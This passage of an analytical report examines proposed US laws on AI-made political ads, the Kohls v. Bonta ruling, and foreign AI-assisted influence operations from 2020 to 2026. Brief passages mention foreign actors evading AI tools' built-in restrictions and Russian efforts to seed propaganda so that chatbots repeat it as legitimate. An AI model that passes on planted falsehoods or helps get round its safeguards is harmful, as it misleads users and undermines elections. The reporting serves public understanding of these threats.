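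Cooksey also objected that the FEC had no technical expertise in AI, and that a court would probably strike down any ban on deceptive AI ads because it would restrict political speech based on its content. He thought the danger was mostly hypothetical because campaigns had made so little use of AI. He added that doctored pictures were nothing new, recalling that in 1950 Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff had circulated a composite photograph of a rival, Millard Tydings, with a former leader of the American Communist Party.

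The argument about authority is the strongest of these, because it rests on the statute's wording and how the FEC had long applied it. The claim that campaigns hardly used AI was out of date within two years. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) found that AI-made ads were spreading through federal, state and local races by the 2026 midterms.

Two Democratic commissioners, Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, defended the interpretive rule as an important bipartisan step, but in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* they also called it only "a small piece of the puzzle".

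### The AI Ads Act

Two days before the FEC's decision, Schiff had introduced a bill to change the statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Ads Act* (2024), H.R. 9639, lists 18 other Democrats as original sponsors. *Bipartisan group of lawmakers convinced AI legislation to break through Congressional deadlock* (Merica, 2024) also names two Republican co-sponsors, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Lori Chavez-DeRemer of Oregon. Fitzpatrick said that the FEC "does not have the teeth" to protect the election. The bill's supporters therefore largely agreed with Cooksey about the FEC's authority.

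Schiff called the bill "the lowest hanging fruit there is" and said much more would be needed. He and Fitzpatrick expected little opposition but did not think it would pass that year, and it didn't. Schiff reintroduced it in the Senate on July 27, 2026, with Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, leading it in the House. The Senate's *AI Ads Act* contains the same amendments as the 2024 bill.

Section 2 would add a phrase to both parts of §30124 so that fraudulent misrepresentation includes using content made "in whole or in part" with generative AI. This would put the position in the FEC's interpretive rule into law, preventing a future commission from taking the opposite view, but would not make any new conduct illegal.

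Section 3 contains the substantive changes. It removes the words that limit subsection (a) to candidates and their staff, so the ban would apply to any person, including parties, outside groups and private citizens. It also deletes the requirement that the matter be "damaging" to the candidate or party being impersonated. In both subsections, it extends the ban to impersonating any "real or fictitious political committee or organization", which would help against fundraisers who invent an official-sounding group and collect money for it.

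The clearest case for the bill is a robocall before the January 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote. Subsection (a) currently covers such a call only if a federal candidate or a candidate's agent is behind it. Schiff's bill would cover it no matter who made it.

But the core of the offense is still falsely claiming to act for somebody else. An AI-made video of a polling place on fire, for example, would be deceptive but would not impersonate anyone, so the bill would not ban it. The bill's supporters have described it more broadly than its text supports. In the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill to Combat Fraudulent AI Generated* (2026), Khanna said it would ban AI content "that deceives the public about candidates or elections".

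The bill also does not require labels on AI content, although Schiff had asked the FEC for such a requirement in October 2023. In *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*, Max Tani of Semafor (2026) doubted that a law could separate AI-made content from human work once AI is built into ordinary editing tools. A labeling rule would depend on that distinction, but Schiff's bill hardly does, because impersonation would be illegal with or without AI.

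### Pratt, Collins and the foreign bribe video

According to Tani, the 2026 version was partly a reaction to Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality TV star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles with the help of many AI-made videos. Schiff nevertheless says that Pratt's videos would stay legal because they do not claim to come from his opponents' campaigns or to be real footage of them. He gave this reason in an August 2026 article for The Sacramento Bee, reprinted in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *In New Sacramento Bee Op-Ed, Sen. Schiff Calls for New Guardrails*, and described videos by Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor, the same way.

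His conclusion is right, but only the first of these reasons comes from the bill, which does not mention real or fake footage. The bill would probably not have applied to Pratt's and Hilton's races even if they had impersonated their opponents, because they were running for local and state office and §30124 is part of a law on federal campaigns.

Schiff's example of an ad near or over the line was a deepfake by Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia. It showed the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff, saying things he had never said. Schiff did not say outright that his bill would ban the video, and little in its text suggests that it would. According to Cooksey's account of past cases, such a video is generally lawful now if it identifies the campaign behind it, and the bill does not change the relevant words. Section 3's wider coverage makes no difference here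 because Collins is a federal candidate, so subsection (a) already applies to him. The AI clause in Section 2 makes no difference either. The bill would cover the video only if the FEC or a court decided that making a fake Ossoff speak amounts to claiming to speak on Ossoff's behalf.

That reading also matters for party committees. Axios reported that the National Republican Senatorial Committee had made deepfakes of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reciting comments they had written. The bill would extend subsection (a) to the committee, but the same question would arise as with Collins about whether it had impersonated anyone.

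Schiff's bill does even less about the danger he described in 2019, a foreign-made video of a candidate taking a bribe. If an anonymous account posted one a week before an election, the video would defame the candidate, but it would not be fraudulent misrepresentation because the maker had not claimed to speak for a campaign, a party or any other organization. If the account posed as a campaign insider, the amended law might apply, since "any person" includes foreigners. The FEC would still have to identify the maker, who might work for an intelligence service in Moscow, and its usual penalty is a fine.

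The new wording does fit a different foreign tactic. If a troll farm like the Internet Research Agency invented an American political group today, it would arguably violate the amended §30124 by claiming to act for a "fictitious" political organization. Collecting a fine from an organization in St. Petersburg would be no easier, however.

### Parody and *Kohls v. Bonta*

The bill has no explicit exemption for parody, which worries defenders of free speech because courts have already rejected a broader attempt to regulate political deepfakes. On August 29, 2025, John Mendez, a federal judge in California, ruled in *Kohls v. Bonta* that the state law AB 2839 was unconstitutional. The law let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" fake of a candidate sue if the fake was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Satirists could avoid liability by labeling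 their work as manipulated. The plaintiffs included Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and *The Babylon Bee*, a satirical website.

Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), he found that the state had not met its obligation to choose the means that restricted speech least. It could have relied on defamation law, let only the injured candidates sue, or confined the ban to checkable falsehoods about when and where to vote. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. He thought "likely to harm" was too vague, since the same video might please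 one voter and repel another. He also wrote that a compulsory label, which could fill the whole screen, "would kill the joke".

Mendez's decision comes from a single trial court and protects only the plaintiffs from enforcement of the law, but his reasoning is still a useful guide to how Schiff's bill might fare. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) covers his separate decision earlier that month against AB 2655, a law requiring platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates.

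The bill avoids several of the faults that Mendez found in AB 2839. It targets impersonation rather than deception in general, and it does not make satirists label their work. Deleting the word "damaging" helps in one respect, because the law would no longer treat harmful impersonation differently from helpful impersonation. But Mendez also said that AB 2839 went beyond ordinary fraud because it did not require anyone to be deceived or injured, and a challenger could say the same of a bill that drops a requirement of harm. Schiff's defense would rest on the word "fraudulently", which AB 2839 did not use.

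Schiff's answer in The Sacramento Bee also relied on the word "fraud". His office quotes him as writing, "Proving fraud is a high bar, and it should be". He added that parody had been part of American campaigns from the start and that "nothing in my bill changes that". Past enforcement partly supports him. Cooksey's statement describes a 1993 case in which a satirical mailer by House Republicans' campaign committee falsely attributed statements to a candidate. The FEC found no fraud of the kind the law requires, because a disclaimer on the mailer identified its real source.

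Kohls is a harder case for Schiff than Pratt. His video imitated a Harris campaign ad and used her cloned voice, and California told the court that a voter could have thought it was real. Subsection (a) does not apply to him now, because he is neither a candidate nor a candidate's agent. The bill would extend it to him, and he would then have to argue that a joke is not a fraud. He would probably win, since fraud requires intent to deceive. But a parodist who publishes anonymously, or whose video others repost without its label, could face a complaint and the cost of answering it. An explicit exemption for parody would reduce that risk, although a dishonest campaign could then claim that its impersonation was satire.

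### The PAID Act

Schiff introduced a second bill on the same day, about online influencers. Tani reported that Tom Steyer, a billionaire running in California's Democratic primary for governor, had paid some of them hundreds of thousands of dollars. The payments were public because California has its own disclosure rules for online political content. Federal law has no equivalent rule for influencers paid to post about politics, though the Federal Trade Commission polices undisclosed advertising for ordinary products.

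The Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act, or PAID Act, would require anyone paid by a candidate or political committee for a post to disclose the payment clearly in it. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, leads the House version. The bill applies whether or not the post involves AI. It is more conventional than a rule on deepfakes, because federal law already requires other political ads to name their sponsors.

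One supporter, Craig Holman of Public Citizen, connected the bill to foreign interference. Holman, who had also helped write the 2024 version of the AI Ads Act, said in the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Bill to Improve Transparency of Paid Influencers Promoting Political Campaigns* (2026) that "even some foreign governments" were paying influencers to repeat propaganda without disclosing it. But as Schiff's office describes the bill, it covers payments by candidates and political committees, not by foreign governments, so an influencer secretly paid by Moscow would not have to disclose anything under it. US law already forbids foreign nationals to spend money on American elections, so the difficulty is finding the payments.

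### The bills and the FEC in December 2026

Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so Schiff would have to reintroduce them. His prospects in the Senate should improve, since Democrats won nine seats in the midterms and will take control. In the House, Joe Morelle of New York, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles federal elections, told Axios that regulating AI in campaigns would "absolutely" be a priority for him if his party won the chamber. Morelle's bill would require political ads to disclose their use of AI, which is closer to what Schiff wanted in 2023 than to what he has proposed since.

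Even if the AI Ads Act had been law in 2026, the FEC could not have enforced it during the midterms. The commission needs four members to approve enforcement or issue advisory opinions. It lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, after President Trump fired one Democratic commissioner and two Republicans resigned, and later shrank to two members, Lindenbaum and Broussard. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by December the commission had a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking penalties.

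The Senate was due to vote on December 7 on two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, thought their confirmation likely. That would give the commission four members. Since it needs four votes to act, both Republicans and both Democrats would have to agree before it could penalize anyone for a deepfake.

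## What foreign actors did with AI in the 2020, 2024 and 2026 elections

Russia and Iran ran covert campaigns to influence the 2020, 2024 and 2026 elections, and by 2024 both were using AI in them. Investigators can often establish who ran a campaign and whether it used AI, because AI companies can see what their users do and intelligence agencies can examine the fakes. It is harder to tell how many Americans saw the material, and nobody has shown that it changed the result of an election. James Lindsay explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* that too many things affect how people vote for anyone to isolate the effect of one campaign.

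The intelligence agencies also define "interference" more narrowly than Schiff has. They use it to mean trying to tamper with voter registration, voting or the count, and they call propaganda and leaks "influence". So an official who says nobody interfered in an election may still believe Russia tried to sway it.

### The 2020 election

The fullest official account of foreign interference in 2020 is the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), a joint assessment by the US spy agencies. It does not mention deepfakes or AI. The agencies had high confidence that Vladimir Putin authorized operations to damage Joe Biden and help Donald Trump, and that Iran ran a campaign to damage Trump. They were equally confident that China considered trying to change the outcome but decided against it. The national intelligence officer for cyber disagreed, and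 thought China had taken some steps against Trump, mainly through social media and official statements.

The hacker with "stolen" audio was the closest of Schiff's 2019 scenarios to what happened. Andriy Derkach, a Ukrainian legislator with ties to Russian intelligence, released audio recordings four times in 2020 to try to implicate Biden in corruption. The assessment does not describe the recordings as AI-made. Iranian hackers posed as the Proud Boys, a far-right group, in threatening emails that told Democratic voters to vote for Trump. They also made a video that supposedly showed voter fraud.

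Schiff had also feared that troll farms would use software to write false news. In 2020 the successor to the Internet Research Agency still used people, setting up short-lived troll farms in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria whose workers did not know whom they were working for. Schiff had been surest that Russia would circulate fake videos of police violence. A real video of a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd set off that year's protests over racial justice. Russian trolls exploited the protests, but the assessment reports no fake videos of police violence.

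The declassified text leaves out the supporting evidence, so the agencies may have seen minor deepfakes that it omits. But its judgments are identical to those in the classified version, and a deepfake central to either country's campaign would probably have appeared in them. The agencies did not assess whether any of these operations affected the outcome.

### The 2024 election

In 2024, foreign states used generative AI to target American voters. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the spy agencies, reported in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that Russia had made the most AI content about the election. This included text, images, audio and video, some of it imitating prominent Americans. Iran used AI to help write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish. China used AI-generated news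 anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but ODNI did not think it was using AI to affect election outcomes. Clint Watts had told Schiff's committee in 2019 that China might overtake Russia, but it had not done so in the amount of AI content it made about the election.

ODNI found that AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of these operations but had not revolutionized them. An official who briefed reporters called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", according to Michigan Public (2024). Jack Clark had also used the word "accelerant" at Schiff's hearing five years earlier.

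According to ODNI, the danger depended on whether foreign actors could get around the restrictions built into AI tools without detection, build sophisticated models of their own, and get the results to the right audience. Officials also said foreign AI material could not yet fool existing detection tools, according to CyberScoop's *Adversaries' generative AI use isn't fooling the masses*. This was a better situation than David Doermann had led Schiff to expect, though the officials could only judge the fakes they had found.

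Some of Russia's fakes needed little AI. Russian operatives staged a video in which a woman claimed that Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, had injured her in a hit-and-run. They also altered videos of Harris's speeches. In October the agencies concluded that Russia had fabricated a claim that Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, had broken the law earlier in his career, according to ODNI's *Election Security Update* (2024).

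These accusations resemble Schiff's scenario of a candidate who appears to take a bribe, but a hired performer can make them without a deepfake. A staged video also has an advantage over a deepfake, because software that checks footage for signs of AI will find none.

A classified review of the 2024 election, finished in 2025, found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered, according to people familiar with the review cited in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026). They said that Russia's effort to help Trump was the most significant and that China had targeted specific races. The government had still not published the review in September 2026. If the review uses "interference" in the agencies' narrow sense, its finding does not show whether the propaganda changed any votes.

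### How many deepfakes, and how much they mattered

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared the fears about AI with actual cases. They examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. They sorted the cases by whether the maker seemed to intend deception and, for each deceptive case, estimated what it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

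Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One was a California candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. The other 39, which included four financial scams, would each have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make with actors, video editors or Photoshop. One video that *WIRED* had listed as AI-made actually used a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a News Literacy Project count that found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 US election.

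They conclude that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and that people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe. In 2019, Danielle Citron had said much the same about belief. Their count is good evidence that deceptive deepfakes were neither common nor hard to replace. It is weaker evidence about foreign interference, because it includes only known cases, does not separate foreign makers from domestic ones, and does not measure audiences or votes. The cost comparison is also of little use for judging text. AI saves a propagandist the most money there, because paying people to write thousands of comments is expensive, while a single video can be made for a few hundred dollars.

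The best-known American deepfake of 2024, the robocall that imitated Biden's voice in New Hampshire, was domestic. PolitiFact reports that a political consultant hired a New Orleans street magician to make it, and that the magician said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

Penalties like these may explain why deceptive deepfakes were not more common. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone rather than attack, to limit the legal and reputational consequences. This explanation applies less to foreign states, since an intelligence officer in Moscow has little to fear from American courts or voters.

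The liar's dividend, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a real danger but did not study, also appeared in 2024. In August Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to fake the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had attended and many had filmed the crowd. It would be much harder to refute a politician who claimed that a private recording was fake.

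### The 2026 midterms

In 2024 ODNI and other agencies published warnings about foreign operations, sometimes more than once a week. In September 2026 officials told Congress they would issue no more public warnings before the midterms, according to Matishak. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from members of Congress, unnamed officials and AI companies, and the lack of a known foreign deepfake is weaker evidence that none exists than it would have been in 2024.

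At the same September briefings, officials said AI tools had allowed a wider variety of groups to run influence campaigns, including Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese militia, and others with fewer resources. This fits Schiff's 2019 argument that the tools were becoming cheap enough for almost anyone to use.

In October, two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, described a newer classified assessment to reporters. Matishak (2026), in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, reports that the assessment found Russia trying to hurt the Democratic Party and weaken voters' confidence, and China making targeted efforts. It found that Iran and North Korea were also active, but that no country was trying to hack voting systems or change votes. Himes and Warner's account did not mention AI.

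Bloomberg's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) opened with a stronger claim about AI, that all three countries were using it to "turbocharge" disinformation before the midterms. Further on, it said that they had used AI to plan large propaganda campaigns abroad, but that it was unclear whether they were using the same tactics on the midterms. The evidence that foreign states were trying to influence the midterms is therefore better than the evidence that AI was important to the effort.

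OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, is the most detailed account of how such operations use AI. The company had banned the ChatGPT accounts of two groups, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group ran a fake research organization, the Social Research Center, whose employees in Latin America apparently did not know who controlled it. The group's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though it also seems to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

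*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. This was close to Schiff's original fear about 2016, but the targets were not American voters. Much of the center's published work was its employees' own research. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russians also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Such updates are poor evidence of success because operatives have every reason to exaggerate it. Official denials of some of the group's claims are better evidence that people noticed the claims.

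The Iranian group used seven fake identities of Western journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen online outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The operators used AI to polish the articles and their pitches to editors, and to write social media comments. Most of this material concerned the war between the United States and Iran, but some dealt with US politics. Schiff's forecast that AI would write false news for covert operators had largely come true, although the Iranians still needed editors to accept their work.

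Chinese operators also tried to exploit American disputes over data centers and tariffs. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that the data center campaign spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own accounts. OpenAI was a target and had a commercial interest in presenting opposition to data centers as partly foreign, so its admission that the campaign had little reach is more convincing than its warning that the campaign was significant.

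A newer method spreads propaganda through AI chatbots and does not depend on social media. Drozdiak describes research by CASM Technology, a laboratory that studies online information, which found that Russian actors had deliberately targeted chatbots. In nearly 500 of 3,000 test queries, the chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate. Schiff's scenarios had all involved people seeing a fake or reading a false story directly. With this method, propagandists write for chatbots, which then pass the falsehoods to users who may never see where they came from.

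American campaigns used AI much more openly, as Mike Collins did with his deepfake of Jon Ossoff. Foreign operators could share such material without making any themselves, as Watts had predicted in 2019.

### The cuts to federal offices

As AI made foreign propaganda cheaper, the Trump administration dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had led the spy agencies' work on the subject in 2024. The administration argued that these programs curtailed free speech, according to Drozdiak. In 2025 it also ended a center that shared threat information with state and local election offices.

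The free-speech argument has some basis. Foreign operators often repeat what real Americans have posted, so officials who report propaganda to a platform may also put pressure on lawful speech. But the National Intelligence Council found that sharing information with social media companies in 2020 helped them review, and often remove, accounts that Russia and Iran secretly ran. The argument is also weak against public warnings, because they don't remove anyone's posts.

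Bloomberg also quoted White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis, who said in an emailed statement that the administration was taking "decisive action to protect our elections". She mentioned prosecuting election crimes, securing election infrastructure, and protecting voters from fraud and coercion, but not countering foreign propaganda.

In 2026 the government was still gathering intelligence on foreign campaigns, but it had become worse at sharing it. Two days before the midterms, CNN reported, based on interviews with nearly a dozen experts, that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016 (cited in Political Wire, *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats*, 2026). *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also found that federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening. Watts had told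 Schiff that the government must refute a false story immediately, but a county official who sees a fake video of a polling place on election day now has fewer people to ask about it.

### Schiff's response and his warnings about Trump

On June 20, 2026, Schiff and Alex Padilla, California's other senator, announced the State and Local Election Security Act. The bill would authorize up to $10 billion over three years for election offices, and at least half would go directly to local offices, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Schiff, Padilla Announce Federal Election Funding Push to Boost Security, Efficiency* (2026). The money could pay for voting equipment, cybersecurity, storage and staff. The bill would also authorize $50 million to restore the information-sharing center.

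That $50 million is most relevant to foreign influence because it would help local officials learn about threats. Most of the rest would protect voting systems, which the agencies say foreign states are not trying to manipulate. None of the provisions Schiff's office lists would restore the FBI task force or ODNI's center.

He criticized those cuts more directly on July 16, after Trump gave a televised address on election security. Trump said that China had acquired 220 million American voter files and called US elections vulnerable to foreign attack. But such data is publicly available in every state. According to WOND's *Declassified documents touted by Trump* (2026), the intelligence reports that the White House released with the speech found that vote-counting systems would be hard to manipulate widely enough to change a result. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Declassified China intelligence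 fails to back up Trump's false claims* that the files added detail about China's collection of voter data but did not support Trump's claims about 2020.

In his reply, Schiff agreed that foreign governments try to influence American elections, but said Trump had "gutted resources committed to combatting foreign malign influence". He cited cuts to election security grants and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and said that experienced FBI agents had been moved to other work. Most of the statement, though, was about Trump, whom Schiff accused of preparing a pretext to seize voter data and reject the results in November (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Senator Schiff Reacts to Trump's Renewed Election Fraud Claims*, 2026).

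Schiff had given a similar warning in February on ABC's *This Week*, saying that Trump "fully intends to try to subvert the elections" (excerpted in Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sen. Schiff Warns of Trump's Intent to Subvert Midterm Election*, 2026). He pointed to the FBI's seizure of ballot boxes in Fulton County, Georgia, and to the presence there of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. He also wanted Congress to keep immigration agents away from polling places. Neither this warning nor his July statement mentions AI.

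In 2020 Schiff feared that Trump's White House would hide intelligence about real foreign interference. By 2026 he also worried that Trump would exaggerate foreign interference to discredit an election. Himes and Warner shared this concern and rehearsed what they would do if the president seized on an isolated or fabricated piece of intelligence. Foreign states can also exploit fears of interference. Lindsay describes "perception hacking", in which they spread claims of imaginary interference so that people will doubt the result. A deepfake of hackers changing votes could serve either a foreign government or an American politician, even if nobody had tampered with a voting machine.
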